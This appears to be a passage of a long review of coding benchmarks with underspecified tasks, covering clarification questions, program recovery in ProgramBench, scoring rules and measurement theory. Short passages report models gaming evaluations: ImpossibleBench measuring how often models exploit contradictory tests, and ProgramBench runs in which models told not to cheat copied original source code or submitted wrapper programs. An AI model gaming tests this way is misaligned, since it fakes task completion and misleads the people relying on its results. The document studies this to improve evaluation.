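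Ten matching programs are fairly weak evidence even about the model. If a model produces some other behaviour with probability p, the chance of never seeing it in ten attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls below 5% only when p is more than about 26%. Ruling out alternatives that appear as rarely as 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts per task.

Agreement across any number of attempts cannot establish that the shared behaviour is correct, because correctness also depends on what the requester wanted. A model that reads "oversold" as an RSI below 30 every time is still wrong for a trader who meant below 20.

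Asking about disagreements between programs helps only partly. Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1-mini question a simulated user whenever its programs differed. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions, but detrimental collapse also rose, from 23.0% to 48.7%. The model could only ask about points on which its own programs differed. If two programs shared the same basic misunderstanding but treated an empty list differently, the model asked about the empty list, and the answer made the programs agree but left the misunderstanding in place.

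### Finding the right question

To measure whether a model asks about what is missing, testers need a list of the gaps. Fang and colleagues made one for *ClarifyCodeBench*, using 419 LiveCodeBench problems. Two doctoral students removed one to three details from each problem, 690 in all, and wrote down the question each deletion raises and its answer. They also sorted the gaps into ten types, including units, output format and rules for breaking ties.

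The model under test must either write the program or ask one question. If a language model acting as judge matches the question to a listed gap, the model receives the answer. Otherwise it hears that there is no ambiguity on that point. Then it chooses again, for up to six rounds. The main score rewards early questions about real gaps. If hᵢ is 1 when the question in round i finds a new gap and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions and K the number of gaps, then

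$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

TKQR stands for turn-discounted key question rate. A model that faces two gaps, wastes its first question and finds one gap with its second scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. But a model that faces three gaps, finds one with its first question and then stops gets full marks with two gaps still open, because n = 1 and both sums equal 1. A second score partly makes up for this by penalising too few or too many rounds.

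The six models in the first test, from 2024 and 2025, did poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest TKQR, at 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 0.21. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12 and asked only 0.29 questions per problem, although the prompt told it to ask if anything was ambiguous. Giving it time to reason did not improve its score. Without time to reason, three of five models asked about every missing detail of numerical precision, but none found more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules. When a problem had two gaps, the best model found both only 8% of the time.

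The models were sometimes right not to ask. In the card problem, the deleted sentence follows from the rest of the text, so a good model has no reason to ask about it. The failing program started with an empty stack instead of 100 cards, which is a misreading of a sentence that was still there. Another example in the paper asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text. The sample in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA" was deleted, but the word "shortest" remains, so a program that prints "ABCCBA" breaks a stated rule. The annotators checked that each gap was genuine, but these examples suggest that they accepted some gaps that context can fill.

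*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested newer models. It found that 59% of GPT-5.5's questions matched a listed gap, but that these questions covered only 15% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 32% of the gaps, and 45% of its questions matched one. Both models ran with low reasoning effort. The share of useful questions may be somewhat higher, because a question about a real gap that the annotators had overlooked would count as unnecessary.

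CONTRA is a method for choosing better questions. It has a model list many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each, and write three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs for a question on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on a result and most of those for the other answer agree on a different one. With this method, GPT-5.5 covered 37% of the gaps, and half of its questions were on target. The comparison is better than waiting for a model's programs to disagree by chance, because the model has to write programs for a reading it might never have chosen. But it shows only that the answer matters, not that the user has to supply it. For example, the two answers to "should the RSI use 14 days or 2?" produce different programs, though convention would usually settle which to use.

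Models seem to struggle mainly with noticing that a detail is missing, not with phrasing the question. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 gaps in descriptions of research methods, all from cases where someone got stuck trying to implement the method. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an adequate request for clarification in 13.6% of cases on its own, and in 80.6% when told what was missing. In a smaller experiment with 20 program components, 70% of the programs it wrote without the missing detail ran, but only 30% implemented that detail as intended. When the model was given the detail, those figures rose to 95% and 90%.

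In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test with shortened bug reports, models did not question the simulated user at all unless the prompt told them to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes clarification a compulsory first stage. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then one copy of it builds the software without further help while another answers questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and its software passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks.

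The two scores use different units, so the 20-point difference between them isn't the share of failures due to coding. The tasks have about five questions each, and an agent with an independent 87.5% chance of understanding each requirement would understand all five only 51% of the time. Misunderstanding could therefore be the main cause of failure even with a result of 67%. Misunderstandings probably cluster in the harder tasks, so agents likely understand all the requirements more than 51% of the time, but the averages alone aren't enough to separate misunderstandings from coding errors.

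A high asking rate is not in itself a good sign. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask when a question is worthwhile, reports that methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed. A test needs some complete descriptions among the incomplete ones so that a model can't score well by always asking.

### Scoring more than one right answer

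To avoid failing models for defensible choices, Mitsui writes two reference programs for each task. The programs differ in one decision, and Mitsui supplies an input on which their results differ. For the sphere, one program reports an error when the radius is negative and the other applies the formula, so the input is −2. Running a model's program on that input shows whether it made the first choice, the second or neither. The test records the choice without marking either one as wrong.

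Such tasks are hard to make. Mitsui had a language model draft 125 from MBPP problems and kept only 40. In many of the others, the model found no real decision to build on, or the two references also differed in unintended ways. Ordinary tests are a poor substitute because they often don't check the decision at all. Of 600 test suites that three models wrote for these tasks, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

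The same inputs can help a user who does have a preference. The user sees that a radius of −2 gives either an error or −33.51 and picks one, instead of answering an abstract question about invalid values. The choice then becomes an instruction for the model and a test for its program. Mitsui had models find such inputs and compared them with the benchmark's own on 703 programs. The model's input and the benchmark's led to the same classification for 96% to 97% of the programs.

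The disagreements show how a single input can mislead. Some programs crashed on a negative number because of a bug, and the test counted the crash as a deliberate error message. Others followed a third convention that happened to match one of the references on the chosen input. In another task, a bug in one reference made correct programs look as if they had made the opposite choice. Testing each decision with more inputs would catch some of these cases.

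Two references are enough for a choice between two behaviours, but a numerical parameter such as the RSI level has a range of defensible values. If testers accept any buying level from 20 to 35, they could use the two ends as references. An acceptable program must always signal a purchase when the RSI is below 20 and never when it is 35 or above. A program that buys at random between those levels would still pass, so the testers would also have to check that all its signals fit one fixed level.

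## Tasks that state only a goal or show only behaviour

Accepting a range of values works when the description fixes the rest of the program. Some tasks leave out the rules altogether, and researchers call two very different kinds of these tasks "black-box". In a goal-only task, the model may write any program that serves the stated objective. In a recovery task, the model must write a program that trades the same way as an existing one whose code it can't see. The model can only feed the existing program prices and watch what it does.

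Like an explicit task, a recovery task accepts exactly one behaviour, but the model has to find the rules before it can code them. Recovering a hidden strategy takes well-chosen experiments, while inventing a good one takes judgement about what is likely to work, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

### Scoring a program against a goal

The most direct way to score a program written from only a goal is to measure its results, but on Level 3 of AlphaForgeBench the Sharpe ratio probably reflected time spent in the market more than good design. The alternatives are to run hidden tests or have a judge check the program against a list of requirements.

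*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) used both kinds of task alongside a large set of fully specified ones. Particle physicists use the programming language Form to process very long formulas, some with billions of terms. Form seems to be nearly absent from models' training text, so the general-purpose models received the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide with every task. The study compared them with FORM-8B, a small model that Chargeishvili trained on 4,633 Form examples and tested without the guide.

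The fully specified set has 664 computations, each with a known output that the program must reproduce. A second set has 100 instructions that state a goal but not how to reach it. Chargeishvili scored these on whether the program ran. For the 89 whose reference program prints a result, the score also covered whether the outputs matched. The last set has 32 longer problems, and a language model judged each answer against two to six requirements.

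| Model | Fully specified: correct | Open-ended: ran | Open-ended: matched reference | Longer problems: judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM-8B | 97.7% | 83.0% | 18.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8% | 65.0% | 5.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5% | 55.0% | 5.6% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3% | 48.0% | 3.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6% | 39.0% | 3.4% | 12.5% |

GLM-5.3 scores 65.0% or 5.6% on the open-ended instructions, depending on which check is used, and neither number is a good estimate of how often it served the goal.

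Counting the programs that run overstates how many are correct. The clearest evidence comes from a further set of 44 tutorial exercises, where 24 of GLM-5.3's programs ran but only 8 produced the expected result. Only 14 of GLM-5.2's programs ran, but 9 were correct. Scoring only on whether programs run would have put GLM-5.3 far ahead, even though GLM-5.2 had one more correct program.

Matching the reference is too strict a test because many of the instructions omit details needed to reproduce it. Chargeishvili audited the open-ended set by hand and found one reference that multiplies its result by a symbol that is not in the instruction. Another instruction is to find the coefficient of "a specific term", with no indication of which one. FORM-8B may be more likely to produce the missing details because its training examples came from the same kind of pipeline as the references. Chargeishvili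 concedes that this could explain part of its lead.

The longer problems need a judge because ten of them let the model make up its own polynomial, so those ten have no single correct output. The judge, GLM-5.2, had a factsheet on Form's real functions so that it wouldn't give credit for invented ones. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement on the list. The other 22 problems have a single correct output, so Chargeishvili checked the judge on them by running the programs. The judge passed 38 programs by GLM-5.3, DeepSeek and FORM-8B on these problems, and 36 of them were correct.

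That is far better than the judge that accepted every silent failure by Opus 5.5 in the trading test. Concrete requirements such as "correct sign" may be easier to check than general agreement with a description, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. The judge also made mistakes in the other direction. It passed GLM-5.2's own programs on only 10 of the 32 problems, although they gave the right output on 11 of the 22 that could be checked. Some requirements concern the method, so a program can reach the right result and still fail. The judge is there for the ten free-choice problems, but its performance on them is harder to assess because the outputs offer no independent check.

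Chargeishvili also trained a version of the small model only on fully specified examples. It scored 96.1% on the fully specified tasks, but only 29.0% of its programs for the open-ended tasks ran, compared with 83.0% for the version trained on a mixture. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. On an earlier version of the open-ended set, training on 2,316 mixed examples gave 83.2%, while training on 2,465 fully specified ones gave 26.7%.

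Giving the narrowly trained model the syntax guide raised its score from 29% to 62%, so much of its trouble was with writing valid Form, not with deciding what to compute. Its low score without the guide therefore does not by itself show that translating rules and working from a goal are separate skills.

Even tests that check exactly the right functionality can miss part of the goal. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It found that early-2025 agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or code quality. The maintainers wanted code they could keep, and automatic tests of functionality don't measure that.

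Visible tests also let a model write code to pass the tests instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* measures how often this happens by altering tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that the tests contradict the description. A program can then pass only by departing from the description, so the pass rate measures how often a model exploits the tests. Hiding the tests prevents a model from writing code to match them, but it may still find another way to pass without doing the task.

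### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of program recovery described here, with 200 tasks ranging from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. Yang and colleagues built each task from an open-source project, with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing most of the work:

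1. The agent compiles the project into an executable, the file that a computer actually runs.
2. It studies the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, then writes new tests. Each test records what the program does with some input, such as the text it prints or the files it creates.
3. Automatic checks flag weak tests for revision and discard any that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes.
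4. The agent strips out the source code. What remains is the executable, its usage documentation and any sample files that a model could not reasonably make for itself, such as images.

The model can run the executable any number of times within a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours, but it can't read the file's contents or use the internet. It chooses a programming language, writes its own version and supplies a script that builds it. The hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, then compare the two programs' behaviour.

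These tests are fairly thorough. In a sample of 100 projects, they ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original code, while the developers' own tests ran 56.8%. But a program that passes them all may still behave differently from the original.

None of the nine models in the first experiment fully solved any task in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not reach 95% on any task.

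The zeros partly reflect how demanding the main score is. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.5% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 is

$$0.995^{770} \approx 0.02$$

Real tests are not independent, since one bug can cause dozens of them to fail, but a program can still be close to the original and count as a failure. Scoring by the share of tests passed gives such programs partial credit. Yang and colleagues use that share only to compare models, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

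Models also stopped long before they had to, submitting their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT 5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one step, whereas Sonnet 4.6 typically used 868 commands. The harness was deliberately simple, and one that pushed agents to keep testing might have produced higher scores. The first results may therefore be well below what the models could achieve.

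They also went out of date quickly. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang, reports that one week after the launch, GPT 5.5 became the first model to solve a task. Independent testers of a later model, Claude Fable 5, could not readily tell whether they were getting that model or a lesser one under the same name. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so a score recorded there for Fable 5 may belong to a different model.

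Models appear more capable in other tests of program recovery. Yang and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a smaller test with hand-crafted tasks, whose 2026 report is subtitled "Evidence AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Results evidently depend a great deal on the choice of programs and tests.

### Copying and remembering

A separate experiment supports the internet ban. Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine language-model judges then read the record of each run to check whether the model had found the original source code or submitted a "wrapper", a program that only passes its input to the original executable. A majority of judges flagged 36% of tasks for Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini.

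Most of these cases involved looking up source code. Either trick could earn a high score on the hidden tests because the copied behaviour is genuine, and the program's output would not show that the model had skipped working out the rules. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most, so the exact rates are uncertain, and blocking access was safer than trying to detect cheating afterwards.

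A model may also remember the source code from its training data, since the originals are public and many are famous. Yang and colleagues tried to make this harder by requiring a different programming language from the original's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, as expected if they had relied on memory, but all three GPT models gained 4.2 percentage points and the other models' scores barely changed. The rule also pushed models towards Python, and some may write better code in Python. A model can also translate remembered code into the new language, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the score comes from memory.

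### Can a model find what the tests check?

The main objection to ProgramBench is that some tasks may be impossible with the material provided, because the agent that writes the tests can read the source code and the model being tested can't. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a program that behaves normally until it receives one particular string. If that string were eight lowercase letters, there would be 26⁸, or about 209 billion, candidates. Anyone who knew the string could observe the behaviour, but a model without the source code would have practically no chance of discovering it.

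Yang and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that a model can discover any behaviour a test expects by running the same command as the test, but this only helps if the model has some reason to try that command. Their defence therefore depends mainly on their audit of all 200 tasks, which found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation.

The forum post offers a counterexample from one of the tasks, seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the post, the tests cover two subcommands that the documentation given to the model doesn't mention, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and one that counts short sequences. If this is right, the audit missed them. A single program can't show how common the fault is, but it is a reason to recheck an audit result of zero.

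A single undiscoverable test rules out a perfect score, but a model can fail 38 of 770 tests and still reach 95%. Undiscoverable behaviour alone would keep models below 95% on most tasks only if it made up more than 5% of the tests in each of those tasks, and nobody has shown anything close to that. The objection is therefore strong against reading "0% solved" as a measure of ability, but weaker against the finding that the first nine models fell well short of the originals.

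When asked in the interview with Snorkel AI whether the tasks were impossible, Yang recalled that people had said the same about SWE-bench when it came out. Models later solved most of the SWE-bench tasks, and GPT 5.5's early success proves that at least one ProgramBench task is possible. This answers people who think the tasks are too hard, but a better model would not help if a task left out necessary information.

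A more useful reply would be to have a second agent explore each program without the source code and list every command it finds. Testers could then set aside any test that relies on an unlisted command. They would lose a few hard but fair tests, because the second agent would miss some commands that a better agent might find.

### Choosing what to try

ProgramBench requires a model to discover what a program does and to write another that does the same. Two studies of older models examine only the first task.

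In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 96 hidden systems of six kinds: algorithms, electronic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and game opponents. In most of them, a model chooses an input, sees the result and repeats this 10 or 20 times, then predicts the results for new inputs. For the puzzles it must find the hidden answer, and for the games it must beat an opponent with a fixed strategy.

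Some of these black-box tasks reveal part of their internal workings. In the circuit tasks, the model receives the output of every component, and in the algorithm tasks it can query the values of variables partway through. The model also receives a right-or-wrong result for each test answer before it gives the next one, so it can keep learning during the test.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the 19 models and came first in five of the six kinds of task when models had 10 queries. It scored above 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor exploration. The models did not plan an efficient series of queries or adapt it well to what they had already seen.

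A model that explores poorly can fail even if it interprets every answer correctly. Suppose a program's hidden rule is to buy whenever an indicator is below some whole number from 1 to 100. A model that always tries the middle of the remaining range needs at most seven queries to find the number, but one that works upwards from 1 may need 99. With a limit of 20 queries, the second model will usually fail.

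Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, separated choosing queries from using the answers. The hidden systems were short programs that process lists of numbers, rules that define which strings of letters are allowed, and an economic formula with unknown weights. In one condition, GPT-4o saw 2 to 100 randomly chosen examples. In the other, it saw 10 examples and then had 5 to 50 rounds to try its own inputs.

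GPT-4o's results stopped improving after about 10 random examples. A statistical method that weighs possible rules by how well they fit the data kept improving with more examples, so the extra examples contained useful information. Letting GPT-4o choose its own inputs raised its scores on all three kinds of system.

The failures that Geng and colleagues describe are mostly errors of interpretation. The researchers examined 20 bad answers for each kind of system, all from the condition with random examples. For the list programs, 17 of the 20 answers gave an unnecessarily complicated rule. For the economic formula, 16 missed information in the data. GPT-4o did not choose what to try in this condition, so poor choices cannot explain these errors.

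There is also some evidence that GPT-4o chose its inputs poorly. When the researchers gave those inputs to the statistical method, they were not consistently more informative than random ones. GPT-4o still benefited from choosing them, since a second copy of GPT-4o that was only given the same inputs and results did worse.

Geng and colleagues conclude that a model gains by testing its own hypotheses. This is plausible, but the second copy also lacked the notes that the first wrote while choosing its inputs, and their absence may explain part of the difference. Giving the second copy the notes along with the data would help separate the two explanations.

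Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have probably improved at both exploration and interpretation. Neither study required a finished program, so neither shows how discovery errors and coding errors combine. ProgramBench suggests that exploration remained a weakness in 2026, at least for some models. Yang and colleagues analysed four models and found that between 23% and 34% of their actions ran or inspected the original program. For GPT 5.4, which used 17 commands, that is only about four to six attempts to learn how the original behaves. One command can try many inputs, but this is still very little exploration for a program with hundreds of tested behaviours.

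### One objective, with and without its formula

In optimisation, testers can hide a goal's formula while using it to score every answer. Nguyen and colleagues did this in SCOPE, where the solver gets the full formula, hints about it or no formula, depending on the condition. All three conditions share one objective, so in principle their scores have the same unit, unlike scores from the three tiers.

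When the formula is hidden, SCOPE has a language model write substitute formulas. The model sees which of two earlier solutions scored better, but not their scores. An ordinary search program then uses the substitutes to look for promising solutions and submits up to 64 of them to be scored by the hidden formula. Checks against a substitute don't count towards the 64, so the search can consider far more candidates than it submits.

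One of the problems is to choose people in a network so that a message spreads from them as widely as possible. Nguyen and colleagues tested it without the formula and, in a separate experiment, with hints. Lower scores are better, and "size" is the number of people:

| Experiment | Size | Search with the full formula | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 100 | −0.340 | −0.331 |
| No formula | 200 | −0.341 | −0.331 |
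| Hints | 100 | −0.347 | −0.331 |
| Hints | 200 | −0.338 | −0.322 |

SCOPE comes within 3% of the full-formula search when it has no formula, and within 5% when it has hints. The table isn't enough to tell whether hints help, because the full-formula scores also differ between the two experiments. This suggests that the problems or settings were not quite the same, even though the objective is nominally identical.

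Another difficulty is that the full-formula condition runs the search program directly on the true objective, usually with many more evaluations, instead of testing a language model that knows more. On PeakRoute, a route-planning problem with 100 locations, that search scored 0.535 with 1,968 evaluations and 0.952 with 64 (lower is better). SCOPE scored 0.539 without the formula, using 64 real evaluations and as many substitute ones as it needed. On FleetSpan, a problem about planning routes for a fleet of vehicles, SCOPE beat the 1,968-evaluation search by 14.8%.

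So the solver with complete information does not always do best. A substitute formula can guide a search better than the true one if it changes more smoothly from one solution to the next, and the number of evaluations can matter more than the formula. To measure how much the formula itself helps, testers would have to give the same language model all three versions of each problem, with the same search program and the same number of each kind of evaluation.

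## What a gap between tiers can and cannot show

A program's score depends on the model that wrote it, the task, the information in the specification and the scoring rule. Let Y(T, i, r) be one model's average score on a set of tasks T, given information i and scored by rule r. If E stands for the explicit tier and G for the goal-only tier, the gap between them has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
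\text{gap} ={}& \big[Y(T_E,E,r_E)-Y(T_G,E,r_E)\big] && \text{(tasks)}\\
&+\big[Y(T_G,E,r_E)-Y(T_G,G,r_E)\big] && \text{(information)}\\
&+\big[Y(T_G,G,r_E)-Y(T_G,G,r_G)\big] && \text{(scoring)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The formula contains four averages, and a tiered test measures only the first and the last. The gap therefore equals the effect of information only if the tiers have equally hard tasks and the same scoring rule.

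Suppose a model passes 90% of the explicit tasks and 50% of the goal-only ones, on hidden tests of the same kind, so the gap is 0.4. The testers then write out full rules for the goal-only tasks, and the model still passes only 50% because those tasks need harder algorithms. The task part of the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the information part is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Missing information can also lower a model's score without producing a gap. If a model passes 60% of both tiers but would pass every goal-only task with full rules, the information part is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The task part is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 because the goal-only tasks are easier for the model, so the two parts cancel.

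In real tests, the parts of a gap that come from the tasks and from the scoring can each be large. On the indicator tasks in AlphaQT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 32 percentage points between two levels that both state the values a program needs. For scoring, METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged), their acceptance rate was about 24 points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The tasks, instructions and programs were the same under both scoring methods. METR does not interpret the difference as a limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

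The tiers may also differ less in the information they provide than you would expect from their labels. In AlphaForgeBench, Zhang and colleagues include the same material with every query, including definitions of all the available indicators and a worked example, so even with a goal-only query the model has a list of the indicators it can use.

### What each comparison holds fixed

| Comparison | Same tasks? | Same scoring? | What changes |
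|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, AlphaForgeBench levels | No | Yes, the Sharpe ratio | Detail and tasks |
| Luo and colleagues, AlphaQT-Bench levels | No | Yes | Difficulty of the calculation |
| Chargeishvili, sets of Form tasks | No | No | Detail, tasks and scoring |
| Zi and colleagues, PartialOrderEval | Yes | Yes | Amount of detail, including hints about method |
| Akli and colleagues, altered descriptions | Yes | Yes | A constraint, the wording or the typing |
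| Xie and colleagues, VeriContest | Yes | Yes | English, formal logic or both |
| Pu and colleagues, LHAW | Yes | Yes | One or two pieces of information |
| Ji and colleagues, UnderSpecBench | Yes | Yes | Clarity of the instruction |
| Nguyen and colleagues, SCOPE | Nominally | Yes | Formula, search method and number of evaluations |
| METR, maintainers' reviews | Yes | No | Scoring only |

The way testers choose tasks can create a drop in scores even when the tasks and the scoring stay the same. If they keep only the tasks that a model solved with the full description, some of those successes were lucky, and the model would do worse on a second attempt with the same description. This may account for part of the drop from 100% in LHAW. Running the full descriptions again after choosing the tasks would remove the problem.

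### A harder tier or a different order

If every model does worse on a tier, the tier is harder, but any of the three parts could be the reason. A change in the models' ranking between tiers is more informative, because it is hard to explain with a single ability.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this precise. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies to language models. Each model m has an ability θ and each task n has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

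$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_n)}}$$

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 2. On a task of difficulty 0, they succeed 95% and 88% of the time, a difference of 7 points. On a task of difficulty 2.5, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time, a difference of 24 points. The spread between models can therefore more than triple even when both tasks test the same ability. These numbers don't carry over to AlphaForgeBench, because the Sharpe ratio is not a success rate. But the example shows why a spread that widens from tier to tier, as it does in AlphaForgeBench, is weak evidence for separate abilities.

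The Rasch model gives each language model a single ability score, and the language model with the higher score has the better chance on every task. If model A reliably beats model B on explicit tasks but B reliably beats A on goal-only tasks, one score per model is not enough. A second score could reflect design skill, but it could also reflect a willingness to take risks or, in a test that allows questions, a tendency to ask them.

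A change in the models' order between tiers also has to be larger than chance would produce. If six models' rankings on two tiers were unrelated, the model ranked first on one tier would have a one-in-six chance of ranking last on the other. DeepSeek's move from first to last in AlphaForgeBench is therefore less striking than it looks.

### When every model scores alike

Models that all score about the same on a tier may have mastered it, or the scoring may be too coarse to separate them. Scoring the same programs again with a finer rule can show which is true. In MintEval, all of Claude Opus 5.5's programs ran, but only 57.5% matched the reference at every step.

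Even with a fine rule, a model that gets a perfect score on a short test may still fail on other tasks. A model with a failure rate of about 3% would pass all 90 tasks in a tier about 6% of the time (0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

The same limit applies to METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that a horizon for 99% success would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%.

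Uncertainty grows as models approach the top of a test. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of latest results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Harder tasks help, but they can change what the test measures. When METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, it concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend.

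A ceiling can also make one model look less dependent on detail than another. Suppose removing some information adds 1 to a task's difficulty in the Rasch model. A model whose ability is 4 above the original difficulty falls from 98% to 95%, while a model only 1.4 above it falls from 80% to 60%. The first loses 3 points and the second loses 20, although the task became harder by the same amount for both.

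### Do the tiers measure separate abilities?

The claim that each tier tests a different skill depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. If the goal-only tier tests design, its scores should correlate with scores on other design tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other skills (discriminant validity). Each tier's scores should also predict results outside the test. For example, explicit-tier scores might best predict how accurately a model translates a program into another programming language, and goal-only scores might best predict how often engineers adopt its designs.

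AlphaForgeBench's published averages allow a rough version of the first two checks, since they can be correlated between levels across the six models. The correlation is 0.99 between Levels 2 and 3, −0.01 between Levels 1 and 2, and −0.03 between Levels 1 and 3.

These figures don't support the idea that the three levels measure separate abilities. The models differ in almost the same way at Levels 2 and 3, which may reflect skill or time in the market. The near-zero correlations are not good evidence that Level 1 measures something different, because the models barely differ at that level. With only six models, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero also runs from about −0.8 to 0.8.

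A better test would split each tier into two halves and compare correlations within tiers with those across them. Noise lowers both, so the standard correction divides the correlation across tiers by the square root of the product of the two correlations within them:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{EG}}{\sqrt{r_{EE}\,r_{GG}}}$$

If the halves of each tier correlate at 0.8 and the two tiers at 0.75, the corrected figure is 0.94, so both tiers measure nearly the same thing. If the tiers correlate at only 0.4, it is 0.5, which would be good evidence for different abilities. (Strictly, the within-tier figures should first be adjusted for the halves being shorter than the whole tier.)

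The models in such a comparison also need to be of similar size. If a test includes both tiny and huge models, scores on any two tiers will correlate strongly because the huge models do better on both. Kearns (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that model size predicts scores so strongly that statistical estimates of "ability" often turn into estimates of size. Kearns instead estimates the abilities and the effect of size together. This fits the leaderboard data better than the standard method from psychology, and it predicts scores on unseen benchmarks better than methods that use size but ignore measurement error.

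### Difficulty from results instead of labels

People assign tier names and grades such as "easy" before any model tries the tasks. Item response theory can instead estimate difficulty from the results. Testers record which models passed which tasks, then search for the model abilities and task difficulties that make those results most likely.

The share of models that fail a task is a simpler measure of its difficulty, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that it also matters which models fail. A task that half of strong models fail is harder than one that half of weak models fail. This matters most when different models have tried different tasks.

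In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the method to check how well METR's task labels, which give the time a person needs for each task, match difficulty for models. They estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Longer tasks were harder overall, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The steps between Levels 1, 2 and 3 could be just as uneven.

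In a tiered test, the method's difficulty estimate for a goal-only task combines the difficulty of the problem with the effect of whatever the description leaves out. The two can't be separated unless the same task also appears with full rules. The method also needs many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that running one model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add independent test-takers. Kwa and colleagues had far fewer models than tasks, so they took difficulty directly from human working time instead.

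Another approach is to rate what each task demands. A language model can do this using written rubrics for the ADeLe scales, from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions and tasks from 20 benchmarks, each with 18 ratings that run from 0 to above 5. Five of the scales concern knowledge, and others cover reasoning or how unusual a task is. Testers could rate the fully specified version of every task in a tiered test. If the tasks from the goal-only tier had higher ratings even when fully specified, the tiers would differ in more than how much of the specification they give.

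### From well-specified to messy work

Much real work comes without full instructions, so it matters whether success on well-specified tasks carries over to it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the risk of an irreversible mistake. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

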